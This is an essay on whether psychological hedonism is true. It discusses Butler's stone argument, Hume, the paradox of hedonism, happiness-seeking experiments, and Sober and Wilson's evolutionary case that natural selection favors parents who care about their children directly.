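# Does natural selection favor desires for things in the world over desires for pleasure?

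## What it means to want something for its own sake

A parent who jumps into a river after a drowning child might want the child to be safe, for the child's sake. Or the sight of the child in the water might be so painful that the parent wants the pain to stop, and rescuing the child is the surest way to stop it. To an observer, the two rescues look the same. Psychological hedonism is the claim that the second kind of explanation is right for everything people do, because their only ultimate desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Philosophers have argued about this claim and related ones since Plato. In recent decades, some have taken a new approach by asking which kind of parent natural selection was more likely to produce. Several popular arguments in this dispute depend on confusing different meanings of "wanting" or "satisfaction", so these terms need to be defined first.

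### Ends and means

Philosophers often picture practical reasoning as a chain of desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street. The desire and the belief together cause a new desire to go to the bar. That desire combines with another belief to cause a third desire, and so on until the chain reaches something the person can simply do, such as standing up. The later desires are instrumental, which means that the person has them only because their objects seem to be means to something else.

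If every desire existed only for the sake of another, the chain of desires would run back forever or go round in a circle, so there must be some desires that this kind of reasoning didn't produce. These are ultimate desires. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) counts an act as motivated by an ultimate desire when that desire is part of the reasoning that led to the act. The argument about the chain shows only that people have ultimate desires, not what those desires are. The wish for an espresso might be one, or it might be instrumental to the pleasure of drinking it.

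Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, made the distinction stricter in their book *Unto Others* (1998), which contains the best-known evolutionary argument against hedonism. On their definition, part of which Brunero quotes, a person S wants M *solely as a means* to E when S wants M, S wants E, and S wants M only because S believes that getting M will help S to get E. For the parent at the river, let M be the child's safety and E be relief from the parent's own distress. The hedonist holds that all three conditions are true of every such parent. The dispute is over the third. If it holds, a parent who stopped believing that a rescue would bring relief should also stop wanting to rescue the child, though this is hard to test because beliefs are hard to manipulate.

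A desire can be ultimate even if the person also wants the thing for some benefit to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. So an opponent of hedonism only has to show that some people don't want to help others solely for their own benefit, even if they do benefit and think about that beforehand.

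A desire can look like a desire for a means to an end when it is really a desire for an instance of that end. Someone who wants to be civil may want not to yell at a drunk who is making noise under the window. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil, rather than a means to civility. A parent's desire for a child's fever to break is related in much the same way to the desire for the child to be well. Philosophers call these realizer desires, and in the dispute over hedonism they can be grouped with the desires they realize.

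### The rival theories

Jeremy Bentham is the standard example of a psychological hedonist. He wrote in 1781 that nature has placed mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." Psychological egoism is the broader claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are for that person's own good, which may include survival, wealth, power or prestige as well as pleasant feelings. Every hedonist is therefore an egoist, but an egoist who thinks that people want power for its own sake is not a hedonist. Both theories describe how people are, while ethical egoism is a separate doctrine about how they ought to be.

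Psychological altruism is the claim that some ultimate desires are for the welfare of others. It allows for any number of self-interested desires as well, so Sober and Wilson often speak of motivational pluralism, the view that people have several kinds of ultimate desire, including some for their own pleasure and some for other people's welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out that egoism is a claim about all ultimate desires and altruism is a claim about some, so one ultimate desire for another person's good, in one person, refutes both egoism and hedonism.

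Egoism and altruism can also both be false. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop whose sermons are the classic attack on hedonism, observed that a vengeful person may want an enemy to suffer, which is a desire for neither person's welfare. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century philosopher, imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. The madman need not expect to enjoy it, since he might arrange for it in his will. More ordinary desires of this kind include wanting great works of art to survive and wanting to do one's duty. The table shows how a single ultimate desire of each kind would affect the three theories.

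| A person ultimately wants | Hedonism | Egoism | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| their own distress to end | may be true | may be true | may be true |
| to stay alive, or to be powerful | false | may be true | may be true |
| an enemy to suffer | false | false | may be true |
| their child to be safe | false | false | true |

Hedonism is the easiest of these theories to refute in principle. It is false if anyone has an ultimate desire for an external state, meaning any state of affairs other than their own pleasure or pain. Even an ultimate desire to have eaten would be enough. The child in the river is the usual example because it also tests egoism.

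Desires are classified by how the person thinks of their object, regardless of who in fact benefits. Suppose John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, without realizing that he is looking into a mirror. If that desire is ultimate, it is a desire for someone else's good, even though John himself would benefit. "Selfish" is also a poor word for what egoists have in mind. A person who wants a well-earned nap that will inconvenience nobody has a self-interested desire, but not a selfish one.

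### Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

On the standard view, a desire is an attitude toward a possible state of affairs, and it is satisfied if that state of affairs comes about. If a farmer wants it to rain tomorrow and it rains, his desire is satisfied, even if he sleeps through the rain or dies before it starts. Feeling satisfied is a separate state of mind that often follows, but it can also occur when the desire has not been satisfied. For example, a parent who is wrongly told that a missing child is safe will feel relieved.

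Williams answered an old argument for egoism by separating "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" from "desiring one's own satisfaction." The argument is that people act only on their own desires, and to act on a desire is to try to satisfy it, so everyone is always after their own satisfaction. These premises support only the claim that people desire the satisfaction of their desires, while egoism requires that they desire their own satisfaction. If Mother Teresa had a desire for other people's good, then satisfying it meant bringing about their good, even though the desire was hers. The philosopher C. D. Broad similarly argued that every impulse belongs to some self, but it doesn't follow that the impulse is aimed at that self's happiness.

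A better version of the argument starts from hunger. A hungry person wants food, but would be disappointed by food that didn't relieve the hunger, so perhaps the desire is really for the feeling of having eaten. If all desires work this way, the parent who wants the child safe really wants a feeling too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* finds this model in Plato's dialogues and answers it with the example of a parent who takes steps now so that young children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will never have the satisfaction of seeing them prosper, and gets little comfort from having taken the steps because the parent isn't sure they will work.

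A hedonist can still insist that the parent is acting for the sake of comfort, however little. But that is a rather strained guess about one parent's psychology, whereas the argument from hunger was supposed to be a proof from the nature of desire. The example shows that the proof fails, although the guess could still be right.

The proof would fail even if desire and pleasure were closely tied. Galen Strawson and some other philosophers hold that to desire that something be so is just to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming so and displeasure in its seeming not so. On that theory, the farmer's desire is a disposition to be pleased by signs of rain, but what he desires is still rain.

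### What natural selection could and could not tell us

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait spreads through a population because its bearers leave more descendants than others do. The effect for which selection favored a trait is the trait's evolutionary function. A proximate mechanism is whatever inside the organism produces a behavior now, such as a reflex, a feeling or a desire. A desire's function can differ from its object. The desire for water may exist only because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it is still a desire for water. The function of human parental care is fairly clear, since children who get care are likelier to survive and have children of their own, but the mechanism is an open question. An ultimate desire for the child's welfare would serve the function. So would a strong desire to avoid distress, in a parent who by nature always feels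 distress when the child is in trouble. Because both mechanisms serve the same function, we cannot infer the parent's motive from the function alone.

The word "altruism" adds to the confusion because biologists apply it to any behavior that lowers the actor's own fitness (roughly, its number of descendants) and raises another's, whatever the motive, and even if the actor has no mind. Stich notes that a plant can be an altruist in this sense. A mother with an ultimate desire for her own child's welfare is a psychological altruist but typically not a biological one, because her care leaves her with more descendants rather than fewer.

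### Why sacrifice and introspection leave the question open

People sometimes give up everything for others, but these cases may not settle the question without biology, because egoists can explain them too. The usual example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save those around him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) follows several arguments and replies about this case. If anyone could ask him, the soldier would presumably say that he wanted to save the others, or that it was his duty, and he would find the idea that he was looking after himself ridiculous. The egoist replies that the soldier is lying or deceiving himself, and that he preferred death to years of guilt he knew he could not live with if he held back.

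That may be true of some soldiers, but the egoist needs it to be true of all of them and has given no reason to think so. Guilt also seems to presuppose that the soldier already cared about doing right, which would be a desire for something other than his own welfare. I don't think this second objection is decisive, since a hedonist could treat guilt as a pain that upbringing has attached to certain beliefs, without any prior desire.

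The egoist can also reply that the soldier's strongest desire at that moment was to jump on the grenade, and that anyone who acts on their strongest desire is serving their own interest. This makes egoism true only by making it trivial. A second soldier who pushes somebody else onto the grenade to save himself also does what he most wants, so on this reading the two men are equally selfish. Egoists mean to offer a theory that observation could in principle refute, but this version can't be refuted that way because it doesn't distinguish between the two soldiers.

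The guilt reply is therefore the one to take seriously. It is weak as a universal claim, but it can be adapted to any single case. In a story that may not be true, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion said that he had just refuted himself. Lincoln answered that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which he would not have had all day if he had left the old sow to worry. Someone can give Lincoln's answer about any good deed, so adding more examples of good deeds doesn't end the argument.

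Asking people about their motives doesn't settle the question either. Francis Hutcheson appealed to the honest farmer who says he loves his children "without any design of good to himself." David Hume asked what self-interest could motivate a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. He concluded that egoists have the burden of proof, which seems a fair starting point. But the farmer's word is good evidence only if he can tell an ultimate desire from an instrumental one by introspection. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own behavior and mostly offer plausible theories about them. Later experiments on "choice blindness," summarized in the review *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, support a similar conclusion. Experimenters secretly switched the faces that people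 had picked, and many participants missed the switch and justified a choice they had never made.

The newest evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine features, and then report how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted the choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists' average prediction for homes was 0.44. Outside observers who saw the same choices estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers probably weren't just inferring the weights from their own behavior.

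This is encouraging for the farmer, but it concerns a different question. People can know how much a feature counts in their decisions without knowing why it counts. A mother could accurately report that her child's safety outweighs everything else in her decisions and still be unable to tell whether she wants it for its own sake or for the relief it brings her.

Sober and Wilson turned to evolution because they thought that neither common sense nor the older philosophical arguments could settle the question. They chose parental care as their test case because human parents help their children a great deal for many years, and natural selection almost certainly helped shape that behavior. They proposed that a parent who cares about the child directly would be the more reliable caregiver. Of the forms of egoism, they chose to argue against hedonism, which they called the version "most difficult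 to refute." A single ultimate desire for food would be enough to refute it, but such a desire is hard to demonstrate because people would also be pleased to get almost anything they could want for its own sake.

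## Butler's argument that pleasure depends on wanting other things

Joseph Butler thought that the pleasure people take in eating was evidence of a desire for food. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), on loving one's neighbor, he observed that nobody would enjoy eating food any more than swallowing a stone if they didn't already have more appetite for one than the other. Since the pleasure depends on a prior appetite, Butler concluded that the appetite is for the food, as distinct from the pleasure of eating it.

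Many philosophers thought this argument refuted hedonism. C. D. Broad, in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930), wrote that Butler killed the theory so thoroughly that he sometimes seems "to be flogging dead horses." Later critics, including Sober, replied that Butler's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. They are right, but the premises still weaken hedonism somewhat.

### Self-love and the particular passions

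Butler distinguished two kinds of motive. Self-love is a person's general desire for their own happiness, and only creatures that can think about their own interests have it. It leads people to seek external things only as a means to happiness. The particular passions, such as hunger, anger, ambition and compassion, "rest in the external things themselves." Hunger is a desire for food, and revenge is a desire to harm an enemy. Sleep also counts as external in this sense, since it is distinct from the pleasure of sleeping.

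Butler called an action "interested" only if it came from self-love. By that standard, a man who ruins himself to hurt an enemy is no more self-interested than one who ruins himself to save a friend. Benevolence is one passion among many, and no more opposed to self-love than ambition or a love of the arts is. Butler thought that people have too little self-love, because they sacrifice their known interests every day to a whim or a grudge. Broad agreed, and added that people who consistently pursued their own happiness would behave much like benevolent ones.

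The man who ruins himself for revenge shows that people don't always pursue their greatest happiness over a lifetime, but he is not a counterexample to hedonism. Stewart (1992) notes in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism* that Butler sometimes uses "self-love" to mean the desire for the greatest pleasure over one's whole life, and sometimes the desire for some pleasure or other. The vengeful man sacrifices his long-term happiness, but he may still be after the immediate pleasure of seeing his enemy suffer. Butler needed the argument about the stone to rule out that possibility.

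### Where the argument breaks

Sober and Wilson call this argument "Butler's stone." Their reconstruction of it runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes feel pleasure.
2. When they do, it is because they wanted some external thing and got it.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The first premise is safe, but the second is too strong. Broad's counterexample is the smell of violets, which can please someone who had no wish to smell anything. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, adds a cool breeze and a colorful sunset. Stewart considers unexpected pleasures irrelevant because hedonism is a theory about what people act for, and nobody acts for a pleasure they don't anticipate. That seems right about hedonism, but such pleasures are still counterexamples to a premise about all pleasures. And someone who was once surprised by the pleasure of smelling violets may seek them out next time for that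 pleasure.

Pain is a further difficulty for Butler, who admitted that a person with self-love and no particular passions would still have one thing to pursue, avoiding pain. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Stewart cites, asked why pleasure should depend on particular passions if pain does not. The question matters for the parent at the river because the hedonist says the parent rescues the child to end a pain. Butler could answer that the sight of the child in the water is painful only because the parent already loves the child. But he would need a separate argument for this, since a burn hurts whatever one wanted beforehand.

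Tilley repairs the second premise by limiting it to some pleasures. The revised premise is that we get some pleasures from external things only because we wanted those things. For example, coming second in a race will please a runner who wanted to be in the top three, but disappoint one who cared only about winning. This weaker premise is plausible, and it is enough for Butler's argument because he needs only one counterexample.

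The remaining trouble is in the last step. If the runner is pleased because she wanted to be in the top three, then she did want to be in the top three. It doesn't follow that she wanted this for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Sober and Wilson, shows the problem with two causal chains. Butler's premise supports the first:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

The hedonist accepts all of this and adds a link at the front:

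ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

In the second chain, the person wants pleasure at the beginning and feels it at the end. The feeling can't come before the eating, but the desire for it and the expectation of it can. Sober (1992) observed that Butler's premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that the parent would feel no relief at the rescue without having wanted the child to be safe, but still hold that the parent wanted the child to be safe in order to feel relief.

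The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism gives a stronger premise that would close this gap: a person gets nothing out of playing hockey unless they want to play hockey for its own sake. This makes the argument valid, but accepting the premise already means rejecting hedonism, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reason. The premise also isn't obviously true, since people who take up hockey purely to have fun often do have fun.

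The same article suggests that a person who enjoys helping others may be satisfying a desire for power. Any egoist could give that reply, but a hedonist would have to add that the helper wants power for the pleasure of having it.

### Attempts to close the gap

Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, tried to block the extra link in his own version of the argument, first published in 1751. A good deed will gratify me only if I want to do it. Kames reasoned that until I want to do it, I have no prospect of gratification, so that prospect can't be what made me want to do it. If this reasoning worked, it would be just what Butler needed.

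Tilley shows that the argument doesn't work, because people can expect to enjoy something before they want it. A friend they trust may have recommended it, or it may resemble things they have enjoyed. Limiting Kames's claim to expectations that rest on strong evidence, as Tilley then tries, doesn't help, because someone who has enjoyed many similar things can have strong evidence without a present desire. Even if the pleasure will depend on a desire, the person can expect to have acquired that desire by then.

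A referee of Tilley's article suggested that Butler might be offering an inference to the best explanation instead of a proof. Perhaps hedonism explains poorly why food pleases people more than stones do. Tilley leaves the idea for others to pursue, but it has some merit. Suppose that all pleasure came from satisfied desires, and that all desires for external things came from expecting pleasure. Then there would be no reason for food to please us more than stones do. Anyone who somehow came to expect pleasure from stones would want them, and would then enjoy getting them. So something other than desire and expectation must determine which things please us.

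A hedonist can answer that food is pleasant to a hungry animal because of how its body works, whatever the animal wanted beforehand. This means rejecting Butler's premise in the case of food, which hedonists are free to do. The premise is more secure for pleasures like the runner's, because it is hard to see what could make second place pleasant except that she wanted it. But the hedonist can still ask why she wanted it.

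### Whether Butler was attacking hedonism

Some of Butler's defenders think his critics have mistaken his target, which they take to be reductive hedonism, a cruder theory than ordinary hedonism. An ordinary hedonist believes that someone who wants a new watch really does want it, but only as a means to pleasure. A reductive hedonist believes the desire is just a desire for the pleasure of owning the watch, and that talk of wanting the watch itself is loose speech. Nilsson (2013), in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism*, argues that Butler refuted the reductive theory but not the ordinary one. This reading fits Butler's complaint in the preface to the sermons about the "strange affectation in many people of explaining away all particular affections." It also avoids Sober's objection, because anyone who includes a separate desire for food in the causal chain has already given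 up reductive hedonism.

Darwall, in *History of Modern Ethics*, explains why the argument might succeed against this target. Pleasure, like desire, is usually directed at something. To enjoy eating is to have a favorable attitude toward eating, and when there is no food, that same attitude is a desire to eat. The enjoyment and the desire therefore have the same object, eating. Darwall grants that this doesn't establish any desire for another person's good. Someone who wants a hot shower on a cold day wants something more specific than pleasure, but still wants only to be in a certain state.

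Tilley doubts that Butler's argument refutes even the reductive theory. When Butler writes of an appetite for food, a reductive hedonist will take him to mean an appetite for the pleasure of food. The reductive hedonist can accept the premise on that reading, but it then doesn't support Butler's conclusion. Read literally, the premise assumes what the reductive hedonist denies. Tilley is right that this keeps the argument from being a proof. But it can still persuade undecided people, since most of them will find the literal reading more natural. The larger problem is that hardly anyone has defended reductive hedonism in print, so refuting it would accomplish little.

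Nilsson builds a further argument on this limited result. Employees may want their boss to be happy because a happy boss treats them well. Once they have this desire, they will also be pleased when the boss is happy, and hedonism can account for both the desire and the pleasure. Hedonists have more trouble explaining why someone would want another person to be happy without expecting any outside benefit, because the pleasure of satisfying a desire can't easily explain how the desire began. This is a real difficulty for hedonists, but they could borrow Tilley's reply to Kames and say that people who have enjoyed seeing others happy before may expect to enjoy it again.

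Sober later raised another possibility, that Butler failed to refute hedonism because he wasn't trying to. Near the end of the same sermon, Butler allows that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves until we're convinced it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. That would be an odd concession from someone trying to refute hedonism. The sermon's main purpose is to persuade self-interested people that benevolence won't make them less happy. To do that, Butler needed to show only that people enjoy satisfying their benevolent desires, as they enjoy satisfying their ambition, whether or not those desires are ultimate.

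Darwall reads the "cool hour" passage as a concession for the sake of argument. Butler introduces it with the words "let it be allowed," and early in the sermon he promises to make every possible concession to self-love. The passage is also about what people can justify on reflection, whereas hedonism is about what moves them. In the preface, Butler calls it absurd to say that self-love alone moves mankind. So he did think hedonism was false, but the stone argument supports a more modest conclusion.

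### Hume's version

David Hume took up the argument a generation later. According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), Butler's arguments may have inspired Hume's rejection of egoism, and at least cemented it. In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume put more weight on the order in which desires arise. Hunger and thirst come before any enjoyment of food and drink, and make us seek food and drink directly. Eating then gives us pleasure, which can become the object of a second desire that Hume called "secondary and interested." A person at dinner may therefore want both the food and the pleasure of eating it, but the desire for the food came first.

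Hume found the same order in the passions of the mind. People without vanity take no delight in praise, and people who aren't angry don't care whether an adversary is punished. If we had no desires before self-love, he thought, self-love could hardly ever move us, because we would have felt few pleasures or pains to pursue or avoid. He then asked why benevolence should be any different. We might first desire a friend's happiness, and only later pursue it partly for our own enjoyment.

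A stronger argument than Butler's challenges the hedonist's claim that people want food because they want pleasure. If a desire for food comes before any experience of eating, remembered pleasure can't have produced it. A newborn baby seems the best case, since it seeks milk before it has ever fed. But a hedonist can reply that the baby's first search for milk is a reflex and not a desire, or that the baby wants the discomfort of hunger to stop. And even if people first want food for its own sake, their desires as adults might depend on the pleasure they have come to expect.

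Hume argues for benevolence only by analogy. If we accept that people can want revenge without regard to their own interest, we have no good reason to deny that they can want a friend's happiness in the same way. The analogy is effective against an egoist who already makes an exception for revenge, but a consistent hedonist will say that the angry person wants the pleasure of revenge or relief from anger.

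### What Butler's premise does establish

Tilley thinks the lasting value of Butler's premise is that it answers a common argument for hedonism. According to that argument, people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want because they wanted pleasure all along and are good at predicting what will provide it. But if Butler is right about even some pleasures, people may instead be pleased because they got something they wanted, whatever made them want it. Someone who wanted a friend to recover purely for the friend's sake would then be just as pleased as someone who wanted it for the pleasure, so the pleasure is no evidence that pleasure was the goal. Even if both explanations fit the facts equally well, as a hedonist might insist, the argument fails.

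Butler's argument removes one of the most natural reasons for believing hedonism, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false. The parent's relief when the child is safe on the bank is good evidence that the parent wanted the child to be safe, but it isn't evidence of why the parent wanted that. Butler treated the makeup of human motives as "a mere question of fact or natural history," but his evidence was the way people behave. He believed that God had given people their passions, and he gave no argument from natural selection, which Darwin did not describe until more than a century later.

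## The paradox of hedonism: does aiming at pleasure defeat itself?

Butler also thought that people who care only about their own happiness will get very little of it. In his view, happiness comes from gratifying "particular passions," so someone with no passions for external things would have nothing to be happy about. Philosophers now use the term "paradox of hedonism" for the idea that pursuing pleasure is self-defeating. They often raise it as an objection to hedonism, although it concerns how well a motive works, not whether anyone has it. It might still seem to explain why natural selection would not have produced pleasure-seekers.

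### Mill, Sidgwick and three different claims

John Stuart Mill, who believed that happiness is the only ultimate good, became severely depressed in his early twenties. He concluded that people are happy only if they focus on something other than their own happiness, such as other people's happiness or an art, and "find happiness by the way." He added, "Ask yourself whether you are happy and you cease to be so" (quoted in Dietz, 2018, *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*). Mill still thought happiness was the purpose of life, but he no longer thought people should aim at it directly.

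The paradox got its name from Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, who held a milder version of it. In *Methods of Ethics*, he warned that self-love can crowd out the disinterested impulses that give us much of our pleasure. He concluded that egoistic hedonism is "practically self-limiting" but not futile, because a sensible egoist will stop thinking about pleasure some of the time. He didn't think this was difficult, because people often become so absorbed in the means to a goal that they forget the goal, as they do when they play a game. Even someone who began by wanting only pleasure could acquire other desires, since working hard at something usually makes us take an interest in it.

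These writers run together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- People who care only about their own pleasure get less of it than people who also care about other things.
- Monitoring one's pleasure reduces it.
- Pleasure comes only as a by-product of pursuing something else.

The by-product claim is too strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* gives the example of diving into a pool on a hot day, which is a fairly direct way to pursue pleasure and usually works.

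Dietz offers an argument that would rescue a version of the claim for rational people. He assumes that people are pleased only if they want something for its own sake and believe they are getting it. People who want only pleasure must therefore believe they are getting pleasure before they can have any. If they are rational, they need evidence for that belief, but they can't find any because the pleasure won't exist unless they already believe in it. They are like a patient who knows that a placebo will work only if he expects it to.

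This argument threatens psychological hedonism more than the others do, because people are often pleased, which would be hard to explain if pleasure were all they ultimately wanted. But hedonists have little reason to accept Dietz's assumption about what pleasure is. Unexpected pleasures, like the smell of violets, are a problem for it, as they were for Butler. A hedonist can again reply that some things please us whatever we wanted beforehand. Dietz doesn't claim the case for his account is conclusive.

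The claim about caring only for pleasure has more ordinary explanations. One is that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. They may overestimate the benefits of a higher income and underestimate the misery of a long commute. Another, from the philosopher Michael Stocker, is that love and friendship are among the greatest sources of pleasure, but someone who does everything for their own pleasure can't really love anyone or be a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as another case of incompetence, since a well-informed hedonist would cultivate friendships. But on Stocker's view, a friendship cultivated purely for pleasure isn't real friendship.

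Sidgwick's answer is to acquire a real concern for the friend. That works for someone who believes pleasure is the only thing worth having, but it would not save psychological hedonism. If the new concern is an ultimate desire for the friend's good, the theory is false of that person.

### A self-defeating motive can still be the real one

Sober and Wilson defend psychological hedonism from the paradox without adding any new ultimate desires. According to *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a course handout on their argument, one of their two points is that hedonists can want external things as means to pleasure, and can think about those things most of the time instead of about pleasure. A parent whose ultimate desire is to avoid distress can spend the whole day thinking about a child's fever.

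Even if seeking pleasure is self-defeating, people may still do it. Insomniacs who try hard to fall asleep often keep themselves awake, but they still want to sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hedonist holds that people are moved by what they believe will maximize their pleasure, which doesn't imply that their beliefs are always correct.

This seems to fully answer the claim that the paradox directly refutes psychological hedonism. For about twenty years, psychologists have been testing the separate question of whether people who pursue happiness get less of it.

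### Experiments on trying to be happy

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, separately tested the effects of trying to be happy and monitoring one's happiness. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which they expected to be neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant because of its discords. Some listeners had no special instructions. Others had to try to feel as happy as possible, continually adjust a scale to show how happy they were, or do both. Monitoring lowered happiness as measured by a rating scale and by a cartoon face that listeners could adjust. Trying to be happy mainly lowered their reported mood.

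The researchers called these results preliminary, and their draft of the chapter doesn't give the number of listeners. They also pointed out that monitoring may have made people's reports more accurate rather than spoiling the music, and that the other listeners may have assumed that music must have cheered them up.

In a second study, Schooler and colleagues asked 475 people how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve in 1999, and later asked how much they had enjoyed it. Most were disappointed. On a 10-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.43 points among people who had planned a big party, 1.57 among those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 among those who had planned none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expected a wonderful night were easier to disappoint, and may still have had a better time than those who stayed at home. But people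 who planned to spend more time on preparations were also more disappointed, even after allowing for expectations, which is stronger evidence.

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, ran a better-controlled experiment with 69 young women. Some read a fake newspaper article about the benefits of being happy, and the rest read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a film clip of a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife. Among the 35 who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a less positive balance of emotions, and the article accounted for about 15% of the variation. They also gave lower ratings to two abstract shapes, an indirect measure of mood. The article had no significant effect on the women who saw the sad clip.

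Reading the article about happiness made women try harder to feel good whichever clip they saw, but it made them feel worse only during the happy one. Mauss and colleagues inferred that the cause was disappointment, rather than trying to be happy or being aware of one's happiness. The women who had read the article thought they should be enjoying the happy clip more than they were. If that's right, monitoring one's pleasure is harmless unless one judges it inadequate.

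The same researchers surveyed 59 women and found that those who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives had been fairly free of stress. But their questionnaire included the statement "I would like to be happier than I generally am," which unhappy people are likely to agree with however much they value happiness.

Later studies with the questionnaire gave mixed results. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, linked valuing happiness to more negative feelings but not to its other two measures of well-being. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and partly replicated the association with lower well-being. But people who "prioritized positivity," arranging their days around things they expected to enjoy, had higher well-being. They were also pursuing pleasure, apparently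 with some success.

In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) may have found the reason for the mixed results. Using five samples with 1,815 people, they showed that the questionnaire had combined two traits, aspiring to happiness (treating it as a very important goal) and concern about happiness (which includes worrying when one doesn't feel happy). They dropped the statement about wanting to be happier and added two new ones about concern. In the three samples where they compared these traits with overall well-being, concern had an average correlation of −0.44 with it, while aspiring had almost none (−0.05).

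In one of these samples, 159 women kept diaries for eight days. Those more concerned about happiness were more likely to feel bad about their own feelings during the best event of the day, and feeling bad in this way predicted lower well-being six months after the study began. None of this shows that concern causes unhappiness, since unhappy people have more reason to be concerned.

The result for aspiring matters more for hedonism. One of the four statements that measure aspiring is about valuing things "only to the extent that they influence my personal happiness," which is close to what a hedonist believes about everyone. People who scored high on this scale were no worse off on average, though this result is for the whole scale, not that statement alone.

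For the parent at the river, the relevant goal is to end distress, but most of this research is about gaining pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether avoiding displeasure is also self-defeating. *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life* compared the two goals by asking people about their feelings in daily life. Trying to feel better was associated with less difficulty and more perceived success, the opposite of what a general paradox would predict. Trying to reduce bad feelings was associated with more effort and difficulty, but not with less perceived success. The parent, however, doesn't have to work on the feeling, because getting the child out of the water removes its cause.

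### When would lost pleasure matter to natural selection?

Even if the paradox were true in all its forms, a loss of pleasure would not in itself reduce evolutionary fitness. A parent who rescues a child for the sake of relief, but feels disappointingly little, has still rescued the child. Disappointment might even be useful if it makes people try harder. Zerwas and colleagues note that a student's disappointment with a grade can motivate the student to do better.

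The paradox therefore supports an evolutionary argument against hedonism only if attending to their own feelings makes people worse at tasks that affect survival and reproduction, such as finding food, noticing danger or looking after children.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Happiness depletes me* (Kim and Maglio, 2025), which argues that seeking happiness uses up mental resources that people need for self-control. In one of its studies, according to PhillyVoice, people who habitually sought happiness gave up sooner on dull tasks that required mental effort. Looking after children involves plenty of dull work, so this could affect how well people do it. But habitual happiness-seekers may differ from other people in many other ways, and they might persist longer at child care than at a laboratory task because giving up could harm a child. Psychologists also disagree about whether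 self-control depends on a limited resource.

Older experiments show that reflection can interfere with skills that are hard to put into words. Schooler and colleagues list recognizing faces, solving insight problems and reasoning by analogy among them. In one study, people tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Their ratings correlated at 0.56 with those of expert judges, but at only 0.16 if they first wrote down the reasons for their reactions. In another, people who analyzed why they liked various posters before choosing one to take home were less satisfied with it two weeks later. Analysis did impair judgment in these studies, but it involved putting reasons into words, which is different from noticing whether one feels good. The researchers describe the disruptions as modest, and add that describing a wine impaired untrained drinkers' memory of it but not trained tasters'.

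Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research flips the script on happiness and self-control*, reports a study suggesting that well-being comes before self-control and isn't a result of it. If unhappy people have less self-control, a motive that makes parents unhappy could also make them worse parents, even if they pay no attention to their feelings.

There is little evidence for the extra premise, and none of these experiments came close to testing it directly. A direct test would have some adults keep track of their own feelings while watching a child, and compare how quickly they noticed a hazard with how quickly other adults did.

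Even a clear result would concern what people attend to, while hedonism is about what they ultimately want. The two may be connected, since people who want to feel good have a reason to check whether they do. In the samples that Zerwas and colleagues studied, aspiring to happiness and concern about it had an average correlation of 0.55. That is a substantial association, but many people could still care a great deal about being happy and seldom worry about it. If attention to feelings did make parents less competent, selection could have favored either parents who care about the child directly or hedonists who keep their attention on the child.

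## The case that selection favors caring directly about offspring

Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection would have favored parents who cared about their children directly, because those parents would have looked after their children more dependably than parents who cared only about their own feelings. This argument doesn't depend on the paradox of hedonism, since a parent who cared only about their own feelings could be happy and seldom think about those feelings, yet still be less dependable. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection "is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives," which Stich quotes from *Unto Others*, though they call their case provisional.

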